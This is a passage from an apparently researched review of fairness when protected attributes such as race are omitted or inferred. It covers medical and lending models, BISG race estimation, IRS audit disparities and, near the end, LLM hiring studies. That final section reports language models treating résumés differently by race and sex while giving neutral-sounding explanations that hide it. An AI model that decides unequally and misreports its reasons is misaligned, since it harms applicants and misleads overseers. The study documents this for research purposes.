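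Estimating those probabilities requires data that record people's groups, so these methods still need the attribute in training even though they don't use it in the decision. Zeng and colleagues do not address the case where the attribute is completely missing from training, which they consider a very different problem that may require inferring it from other data.

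## What happened when real models left the attribute out or put it in?

Researchers have compared versions of several medical and lending models with and without a protected attribute, usually race. In most of these comparisons, the version with race is group-aware, meaning the finished model takes each person's race as an input. Žliobaitė proposes using the attribute only in training, so these comparisons can show what a blind model gets wrong, but they don't test her proposal.

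### Screening for breast cancer

The largest comparison concerns a model that predicts a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer from her age, body mass index, breast density, family history, past biopsies, and race and ethnicity. The model helps doctors decide how often she should have a mammogram and whether she needs additional imaging. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refitted the model without race and ethnicity, using data on 931,186 American women and about 3.3 million mammograms.

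They checked calibration by dividing the number of advanced cancers the model predicted in each group by the number that occurred. A ratio below 1 means the model underestimated the group's risk. They also counted the women each version flagged as at intermediate or high risk, roughly the top quarter of predicted risks. These results are for women who had annual mammograms.

| | Black women, model with race | Black women, model without race | Asian women, model with race | Asian women, model without race |
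|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ÷ actual cancers | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Flagged, among all women | 58.5% | 24.1% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Flagged, among women with advanced cancer | 75.3% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Without race, the model missed more than half of the Black women who developed advanced cancer. The ratios of exactly 1.00 are unsurprising, because a logistic regression with a term for each group reproduces each group's total in the data used to fit it. But the ratio of 0.61 is strong evidence that the other features can't make up for leaving out race.

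AUC, the usual summary of accuracy, barely reflected the problem. It fell only from 0.682 to 0.677 overall and rose slightly among Black women. AUC depends on how a model ranks people, and removing race hardly changed the ranking within each group. A developer who looked only at AUC might have concluded that race was unnecessary.

Flagging more women also leads to extra screening, and with it false alarms and unnecessary biopsies, which Kerlikowske and colleagues did not measure. At the rate in these data, about 5 in 1,000 Black women would develop advanced cancer over six years. For every 1,000 Black women, the model with race flags about 344 more and catches one or two more of those five cancers. For Asian women, however, including race leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cancers.

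### Screening for lung cancer

Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, found a similar pattern in a model that selects current and former smokers for screening. Without race and ethnicity, the model predicted only 72% of the lung cancer deaths that occurred among African Americans. The number of people eligible for screening fell by 39% among African Americans, but rose by 108% among Hispanic Americans and 73% among Asian Americans.

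Removing race hardly changed the weights on the other features, so this was not the omitted variable bias of the salary example. Smoking history and the other features couldn't account for the difference in risk. The blind model made the same prediction for everyone with the same features, and most of the people in the data were white.

The model also estimates life expectancy, because screening does little for someone who is likely to die soon of another cause. Including race therefore raises the estimated benefit of screening for African Americans through their higher risk of lung cancer, but reduces it through their lower life expectancy. Landy and colleagues thought it could be unfair to deny people screening because of a life expectancy that discrimination may have shortened. They kept race in the model but also calculated each minority patient's life expectancy as if the patient were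 white, and used whichever figure gave the greater benefit from screening. African American eligibility rose by 13% compared with the standard model, and nobody lost eligibility.

### When the records are worse for one group

A blind model can also go wrong because a feature is more reliable for one group than for another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this problem in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using a model of colorectal cancer risk and data on 77,836 Black and white adults in the southern United States. The model's inputs include whether a person reports a parent or sibling with the disease.

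Suppose that 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have an affected relative, which raises their risk from 1% to 3%. The records are complete for group 0 but miss half of the affected relatives in group 1. In group 0, people with a recorded "no" have a 1% risk. In group 1, 10 of every 90 people with a recorded "no" have an affected relative, so their average risk is 1.22%. A model that doesn't use the group gives everyone with a recorded "no" the same risk of about 1.12%, which is too high for group 0 and too low for group 1. A model with the group as an input can predict a higher risk for a recorded "no" in group 1.

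In the real data, Black participants had a higher rate of colorectal cancer than white participants but were less likely to report a family history of it. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease compared with those who did not. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not help predict cancer. The model without race gave family history an odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. When the model included race and let the weight on family history vary with it, the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

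Unreported relatives alone probably can't explain such a large difference. Even if half of all Black participants had an affected relative, rather than the 5.9% who reported one, the odds ratio of 1.74 would fall only to about 1.29. Some reports of affected relatives may also have been wrong, or family history may predict less for Black participants for another reason. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other effects may contribute, although their finding held when they controlled for income, education and insurance. The model with race corrects the predictions whatever the cause, as long as the cancer diagnoses are accurate.

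### Mixed results for cancer recurrence

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested models that predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Doctors could use such a model to decide which patients need intensive follow-up. The data covered 4,230 patients in southern California, and the models flagged anyone with at least a 5% risk of recurrence. Khor and colleagues chose this low cut-off because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

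| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope for Black patients (ideal is 1) | 1.51 | 1.09 |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rates | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest gap between groups in false negative rates | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Net benefit for Black patients | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Net benefit for Asian and Pacific Islander patients | 65.7% | 67.5% |

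The slope of 1.51 means the blind model's predictions for Black patients were too close together, so it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Adding race largely fixed this. But recurrence was more common in every minority group than among white patients, so adding race also raised many minority patients' scores above the cut-off. The model then missed fewer recurrences among Hispanic patients (9.2%, down from 12.0%) and more among white patients (7.9%, up from 3.1%). It also flagged 81.9% of the Asian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer did not return, up from 64.4%.

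Net benefit counts the recurrences a model identifies and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary follow-up. By this measure, Black patients did slightly worse with race in the model, even though their predictions were better calibrated. Including race did improve fairness on several measures, as Khor and colleagues conclude, but a hospital that cared most about equal false positive rates would choose the model without race.

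They also tried giving every feature a different weight in each group and fitting a separate model for each group. Both approaches reduced overall AUC from 0.75 to 0.73 and made calibration worse. The data included only 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients, probably too few to estimate so many weights.

### Why better predictions may change few decisions

A blind model can lead to the wrong decision about whether to screen a patient for diabetes. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, fitted models to survey data on about 18,000 Americans and assumed that doctors should screen anyone with a risk above 1.5%. The blind model, which uses only age and body mass index, gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with an index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, so the patient isn't screened. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. The model also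 recommends screening a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, whose predicted risk is 1.9% but whose true risk is about 1.3%. Overall, it wrongly advises against screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients and wrongly recommends it for about 9% of white patients.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, asked how much these mistakes matter. They assumed that detecting a case is worth 70 times the cost of a test. If a test costs $100, screening someone with a 2% risk is worth, on average,

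0.02 × $7,000 − $100 = $40.

The Asian patient above therefore loses about $40 by missing the test, and the white patient loses about $9 by having it. Both amounts are small because both patients are close to the cut-off, where the costs and benefits of screening balance. Most people are further away and get the same recommendation from either model, including 84% of Asian people and 93% of white people. The average gain from using race was nearly $8 per Asian person, $1.60 per white person and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic people.

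The gain from using race grows when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. If only the riskiest half of Americans could be screened, the cut-off would rise to about 6%, and a person just below it would lose about $320 by missing the test. In their diabetes study, Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then benefit minority groups roughly ten times as much.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people got the same decision whether or not the model used race. The largest gain for any racial group was equivalent to detecting 17 more cases per 10,000 people. These estimates assume that the models with race are correct, which may exaggerate the benefit of using race.

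The researchers couldn't refit these models without race, so they averaged each person's predictions across races, weighting each race by its share among people with the same other features. Žliobaitė's remedy instead uses the same weights for everyone. Weights that depend on the other features still let those features act as proxies for race, and the resulting average is what an ideal race-blind model would predict.

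The argument about small stakes may not apply to the breast cancer model that Kerlikowske and colleagues studied, where removing race changed the classification of at least a third of Black women. That model also flagged women above a set percentile of predicted risk, which may not be the point where the benefits of extra screening start to outweigh its drawbacks. For diabetes, though, the gains from including race are small enough that a doctor who objects on principle to race in medical models loses little by leaving it out.

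### When the label records a past decision

In a study of emergency care, adding race to the models had the opposite effect on Black patients from adding it in breast cancer screening. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used records of 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. They trained neural networks to predict which patients the hospital would admit, based on age, sex, symptoms, vital signs, urgency and how they arrived. They trained the versions with and without race 50 times each to reduce the influence of chance.

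Sensitivity is the true positive rate (here, among patients the hospital admitted), and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate.

| Patients | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| White | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |

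Overall accuracy was 76.75% for both versions. Among Black patients in the test data, adding race made the model miss about 735 more admissions but raise about 774 fewer false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so these changes nearly cancel out. But for a patient who needs a bed, a missed admission is likely to be much worse than a false alarm.

Adding race to a model tends to move each group's predictions towards that group's recorded outcome rate among people with the same features. Black women had more advanced breast cancer than the other features predicted, so adding race raised their scores. In the Boston data, 28.6% of Black patients' visits and 43.4% of white patients' visits ended in admission. The other features explained only part of this difference, so adding race lowered Black patients' scores.

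The label may be part of the problem. The breast cancer model predicts a disease recorded in pathology reports and cancer registries, while the emergency model predicts a decision by hospital staff. If staff sent home some Black patients who should have stayed, those decisions count as correct in the training data, and a model that uses race can copy them more closely.

Suppose two equally large groups are equally ill, but staff admit 40% of one and 30% of the other. A model with the group as an input predicts these rates. If the other features carry no information about the group, a blind model predicts 35% for both, which is fairer to patients who are equally ill. Žliobaitė's remedy is meant for this kind of label, but Licoppe and colleagues did not test it.

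Their data also can't show how much of the difference in admissions was due to prejudice. Patients' illnesses may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, and some patients may have refused to stay. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more appropriate for auditing such a model than for making its predictions. Zink and colleagues, who favour using race in their colorectal model, also warn that it may not help when the label is biased.

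### Lending

In lending, a higher predicted risk hurts the applicant, so correcting an underestimate of a group's risk makes its members worse off. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform whose model did not use race or gender. If the lender had judged everyone's risk accurately, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers were getting relatively cheap loans for their risk. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men, so women were paying too much.

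The platform did not release its risk scores, so the researchers built their own blind model from the same features. It underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but would have reduced the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would have risen by 1.5 points. AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667.

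Blindness therefore helped Black borrowers and hurt women in the same set of loans. Žliobaitė's remedy wouldn't correct the errors in predicted risk, because it gives people with the same features the same prediction whatever their group. The audit is limited because the platform had to estimate race and gender from names and addresses, and because returns on completed loans can't show whether the lender wrongly rejected other applicants.

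Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained five kinds of model on American mortgage applications from 2021, with and without race as an input. Adding race made little difference to the accuracy of logistic regression and two other methods, but the accuracy of decision trees varied much more, rising in some runs and falling in others.

Samad and colleagues then simulated a lender with $1 billion to lend. Including race often reduced the share of Black applicants refused, particularly with decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method). This is surprising because the models were trained to predict real lenders' decisions, and those lenders had refused Black applicants more often, so a model that copied them more closely should have refused more Black applicants. The researchers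 also assumed that every approved loan would be repaid and every refused one would have ended in default, so the simulation can't show whether the additional loans to Black applicants would have been repaid.

For gender, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a large public dataset from an online lender to simulate different laws. Kelley and colleagues compared three rules:

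- Lenders may collect applicants' gender and use it in the model.
- Lenders may collect gender but may not use it as a feature in the model.
- Lenders may not collect gender at all.

Lenders under the second rule can still use gender to test a model or to change how they train it, which is close to what Žliobaitė proposes. Ovchinnikov's (2022) summary of the research, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, reports that collecting protected information may reduce discrimination and increase profits. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour*, the researchers argue that lenders who have the data could at least measure the bias in their models and reduce it by changing how they sample data and build models. They also want lenders to be accountable for any harm from using the data.

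A developer can't tell the direction of these effects from a model's overall accuracy, which hardly changed in the breast cancer, emergency and online lending studies. Adding race gave more Black women access to extra cancer screening, lowered the predicted need for a hospital bed among Black patients, and would have meant that some Black applicants didn't get a loan. The researchers could find these differences only because they had data on people's race, or estimates of it in the online lending study.

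### Amsterdam's welfare model

Even a developer who tests for bias and tries to correct it may fail. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 pieces of information about each application, and the city trained it on historical data. When early tests revealed bias, the city revised the model. According to the register entry, which was written before the pilot ended, the new version treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality.

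The city then tried the model on real applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and that Amsterdam abandoned the system. An investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, also published by the Pulitzer Center, found that city officials had followed emerging best practices and spent a great deal of time and money.

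The proofs by Lechner and colleagues imply that a model can pass its tests but fail in a pilot if the new applicants differ from the people in the historical data. Reducing bias on one characteristic doesn't guarantee less bias on others. Treating groups more equally than the existing process did is a modest standard if that process was biased.

Other governments knew much less about their own systems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam admitted it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's correction failed too, but the city found out before putting the model into regular use because it compared the pilot's results across groups.

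## Can the missing attribute be inferred, or its effects bounded?

Amsterdam could check its welfare model for bias because it had data such as applicants' sex, age and nationality. Most American lenders can't do the same for race, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about it except on mortgage applications. Regulators still have to check these lenders for discrimination, so they estimate applicants' race from names and addresses.

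### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version adopted by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator of consumer lending. It starts from a census list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. It then updates those shares using the makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is

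P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′),

where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in the area, and the sum covers all the groups.

On the census list, 73% of people called Smith are white. Suppose a Smith lives in an area where 20% of adults are white, compared with 67% nationally, and treat everyone else as a single group. White people are under-represented there by a factor of 0.20/0.67 = 0.30, and other people are over-represented by a factor of 0.80/0.33 = 2.42. P(g | r) is proportional to these factors, so the probability that this Smith is white is

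0.73 × 0.30 / (0.73 × 0.30 + 0.27 × 2.42) = 25%.

In an area that is 90% white, the same surname gives 92%.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. The census puts people of Indian, Chinese and Korean origin in one category, but an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The formula also assumes that census figures describe the people under study, but 83% of the applicants in the CFPB's mortgage data were white, compared with 67% of American adults.

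The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications that recorded race. When a Black applicant was randomly paired with an applicant of another race, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The figures were similar for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but only 68% for Native Americans. Random guessing would give 50%. The test left out 12% of the original sample, nearly always because the applicant's surname was not on the list.

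### Why assigning people to the likeliest group misleads

Analysts often turn these probabilities into labels, either by assigning each person to their most likely group or by labeling only people whose probability of belonging to a group is at least, say, 80%. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can distort the estimated gap between groups.

Suppose 100 applicants live in a rich neighbourhood, 70 of them from group 0 and 30 from group 1. Another 100 live in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who assigns each person to their most likely group puts the whole rich neighbourhood in group 0 and the whole poor one in group 1, and reports a gap of 100 points.

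The alternative is to weight people by their probabilities, so that each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group 0 and 0.3 of a member of group 1. This gives the correct answer here, but not if the lender treats neighbours of different races differently. The first two rows below use lending policies from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

| Approval rates within each neighbourhood | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
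|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups (100% rich, 0% poor) | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Group 1 ahead by 10 points (80% to 70% rich, 30% to 20% poor) | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group 0 ahead by 10 points (80% to 70% rich, 30% to 20% poor) | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The third row shows what we might see if the lender discriminated against group 1. The weighted estimate is too low there, so weighting tends to understate the gap in the cases that matter most to an auditor.

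Chen and colleagues used census data on each applicant's area to estimate race in about 17 million real mortgage applications. Assigning race labels to applicants overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the minimum probability required for a label made the overstatement worse, and a minimum of 90% left 63% of applicants without a label.

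A lender auditing a blind model can avoid the bias in the weighted estimate by using race probabilities that take all the model's inputs into account, because the model's decisions depend only on those inputs. But probabilities based on name and address don't account for income or credit history, and calculating ones that do requires data linking those features to race.

### Using surnames differently

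The weighted estimate is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname makes no difference among people of the same race in the same area, which still allows race itself to affect the outcome. For example, white voters called Smith and white voters called Thomas should be equally likely to register as Democrats if they live in the same area.

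Under this assumption, the outcome rate for each surname is a mixture of the rates for each race:

P(Y | s, g) = Σ P(Y | r, g)·P(r | s, g).

The analyst knows everything in this equation except the rates by race, P(Y | r, g). Because there are many surnames and only a few races, the analyst usually has enough equations to solve for those rates.

Suppose an area has equal numbers of people with two surnames. People with the first surname are 80% white and 20% Black, and the lender approves 62% of them. People with the second are 30% white and 70% Black, and the lender approves 42%. The only rates that fit both facts are 70% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. The weighted method would give a gap of only 10 points.

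McCartan and colleagues use a statistical model that follows the same logic but can't produce impossible results, such as a negative approval rate. They tested it on North Carolina's voter records, which include race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The weighted method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and the new method estimated it at 48.5.

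The new assumption fails when the decision-maker discriminates based on people's names. It can also fail when surnames reveal differences within a racial group, such as immigrants' countries of origin. An auditor who suspects that recruiters reject CVs with certain names therefore shouldn't use this method without adjusting it.

### A racial disparity in race-blind tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race or use race to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The analysis covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed.

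The researchers estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black, using a version of BISG that adds first names. They then estimated the difference in audit rates in two ways. One was the weighted method. The other fitted a straight line to audits against b and took its slope, which is the predicted difference between someone who is certainly Black and someone who certainly isn't. With unlimited data, the results are

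weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

slope estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b),

where D is the true difference, Y is 1 for an audited taxpayer and B is 1 for a Black taxpayer. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other taxpayers with the same b. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher b more, perhaps because they tend to have lower incomes. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope is too high, so the truth lies between them.

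To check the signs, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that gave their race. Both covariances were positive, and data from six other states gave similar results. The true difference was therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. Without the sign check, the bounds that Kallus and colleagues had proposed, which allow every possible relationship between race and audits, were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

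### Why the IRS audited more Black taxpayers

Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among everyone else, the estimated difference in audit rates was less than 0.2 percentage points. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but this doesn't explain the disparity, because the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who underreported similar amounts.

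The main cause was what the IRS chose to look for. Its main programme for auditing these claimants targets overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, rather than all underreported tax, which also includes tax on hidden income.

Elzayn and colleagues simulated other targets using returns that the IRS had audited at random. These audits revealed errors that the usual selection might have missed. Each simulated rule in the table selects 1.45% of credit claimants, the same share as the IRS selected.

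| How the rule selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The largest underreporting came from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who didn't meet the rules (an estimated 27% of returns, compared with 16%), and these mistakes lead to large credit overclaims. One likely reason is that the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

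The target doesn't explain the whole disparity. A rule based on the exact size of every credit overclaim would produce a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 2.0. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes it harder to check whether a claim is valid.

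Targeting all underreported tax would make audits more expensive, because the share of audited claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these claimants costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. But the average underreporting on the selected returns would rise from $5,952 to $10,164, an increase far larger than the extra cost. The IRS might still have to conduct fewer audits at first, because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

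This remedy reverses the disparity, with other claimants audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest moving at least partly towards the new target, and a mixture of the two targets might bring the rates closer together.

The new selection model wouldn't need data on anyone's race in training or in use. This counts against Žliobaitė's claim that the training algorithm must have the protected attribute to reduce a disparity. But the researchers needed estimates of race to discover the disparity, trace its cause and see whether each alternative would widen or narrow it.

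### Bounds from datasets that share a variable

Some auditors can't estimate race, because they have neither names nor addresses. *Beyond Internal Data* considers a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. No dataset contains both savings and ethnicity. The method reports the range of approval gaps between ethnic groups consistent with both sources.

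Suppose the bank approves applicants with high savings.

| | Professionals | Manual workers |
|---|---|---|
| High savings (from the bank) | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Members of group 1 (from the census) | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Only 10 professionals have low savings, so at least 10 of the 20 professionals in group 1, and possibly all 20, must have high savings. Among manual workers, between 0 and 20 of the high savers could belong to group 1. The bank therefore approves between 10 and 40 of the 100 people in group 1, and between 70 and 100 of the 100 people in group 0. The bank can establish that the gap in approval rates is at least 30 percentage points without knowing any applicant's ethnicity.

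The result is informative because occupation is closely related to both savings and ethnicity. If each occupation were split evenly between the groups, the gap could be as large as 30 points in either direction.

In 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true gap. Averaging the possible gaps gave estimates that were close to the true gap on average, but individual errors had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so an auditor should report the range instead. The simulations used only three binary variables, and computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

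### What an audit with incomplete data should report

Tomar argues that auditors should publish each result with a baseline that shows how much it would vary anyway. In the simulated audits described earlier, hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. Tomar also wants auditors to list the methods they compared and to report results for groups that combine characteristics, such as Black women.

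An audit that reports only the gap between groups can make a harmful change look like progress. In Tomar's simulations, setting separate thresholds to equalise error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Where the gap by race or sex narrowed, it was often because the model had become worse for everyone.

Tomar measured the results using everyone's true race and sex, so the simulations don't cover errors from inferring them. An auditor who uses BISG needs to say whether the estimate comes from labels, weights or surnames, since the estimated gap for the same lender can differ greatly between them.

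### Are inferred attributes good enough for training?

Random errors in the labels are the easier case. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a share p of the labels in each group is wrong for reasons unrelated to anything else about the person. The training algorithm then sees a gap of

measured gap = (1 − 2p) × true gap.

When 20% of the group labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. An algorithm that reduces the measured gap to zero also reduces the true gap to zero. If it allows a measured gap of 3 points, the true gap can be 5.

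Errors in inferred labels aren't random, because they depend on people's names and where they live. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, suppose a lender labels everyone in the rich one as group 0 and everyone in the poor one as group 1. If its model approves 50 people in each, the measured gap is zero. But the model's other inputs may favour group 0, so it could approve 50 members of group 0 in the rich neighbourhood, and all 30 members of group 0 plus 20 members of group 1 in the poor one. The true approval rates would then be 80% for group 0 and 20% for group 1.

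This is the worst case for these labels. Each inferred group has 30 wrong members out of 100, so its approval rate can differ from the real group's by at most 30 points, and the estimated gap between the two groups' rates can be wrong by at most 60 points. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* proves a similar limit for learned groups.

Experiments show that even random errors can cause problems. *FairSplit* (2026) uses celebrity photographs to test a training method that needs group labels. The table shows the resulting gap in demographic parity.

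| Group labels used in training | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, which ignores the labels | 52.8 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, the method was no better than ordinary training. The labels still contained some information, so another method might have used it. Randomly shuffled labels also gave no improvement, which confirms that the gains came from the labels. That was much less clear in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, where most methods scored well even with useless labels.

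*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) reports a more gradual decline. Its method compresses a large training set into a small artificial one while trying to represent every group fairly. As the labels got noisier, the results became less fair but stayed substantially fairer than those of ordinary compression. The label errors did more harm on a dataset of faces, where the method lost most of its advantage in accuracy.

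Inferred labels can have a low overall error rate and still miss many members of a small group. In the CFPB's mortgage data, labeling applicants as Hispanic only when their estimated probability of being Hispanic is at least 80% classifies 97% of all applicants correctly but misses 35% of the Hispanic applicants. Those missed include people whose surnames are uncommon among Hispanic people or who live in mostly white areas. A lender that trained a model on these labels might close the gap for the Hispanic applicants it had identified and leave the others no better off.

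The risk is greater when a developer has no outside information about race at all. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, propose a method for this situation:

1. Look for hidden groups of people whose features follow different patterns.
2. Estimate the probability that each person belongs to each group.
3. Remove the part of every feature that these probabilities can predict.
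4. Train a model on what remains, with a limit on how closely its predictions follow the hidden groups.

Lin and Booth report that the method greatly reduces disparities on standard datasets with a modest loss of accuracy. They prove that it can recover the hidden groups under certain conditions, but it cannot determine whether those groups correspond to race. If incomes cluster around a high and a low value, for example, the method might split people into high and low earners and leave a racial gap among people with similar incomes. Methods that use no group labels have the same weakness.

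A developer may do better by asking some people for their race than by guessing everyone's, even if EU law allows the guessing. In the *FairSplit* experiment, losing 30% of the labels did about as much harm as getting 10% wrong. But people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do, so a model that is fair to the people who answered could still be unfair to the rest.

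## Does the argument hold for language models?

A lender can leave the race column out of its data, but résumés have no separate column for race. A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents full of names, pronouns, dialects and explicit statements about race and sex. The résumés an employer uses it to screen contain the same kinds of clue, so the model usually has some information about an applicant's race or sex.

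A language model's training algorithm still can't control the gap between groups, because ordinary text isn't labelled by group. To measure the gap, the developer needs examples whose group is known, but unlike a lender, the developer can write them.

### Realistic hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took more than 100 real information technology résumés and made versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. They asked several language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

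With a short prompt, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 7 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. They also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

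Asking for a brief explanation before the decision reduced the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. The gap rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's group, but the model gave a neutral-sounding reason each time, so the explanations alone would not have revealed the unequal treatment.

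### Editing the model's representation of race

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to race:

1. Feed the model artificial prompts about people with typically Black or typically white names, and average the activations for each group.
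2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by how much it usually varies. Rescaled to length 1, this gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u.

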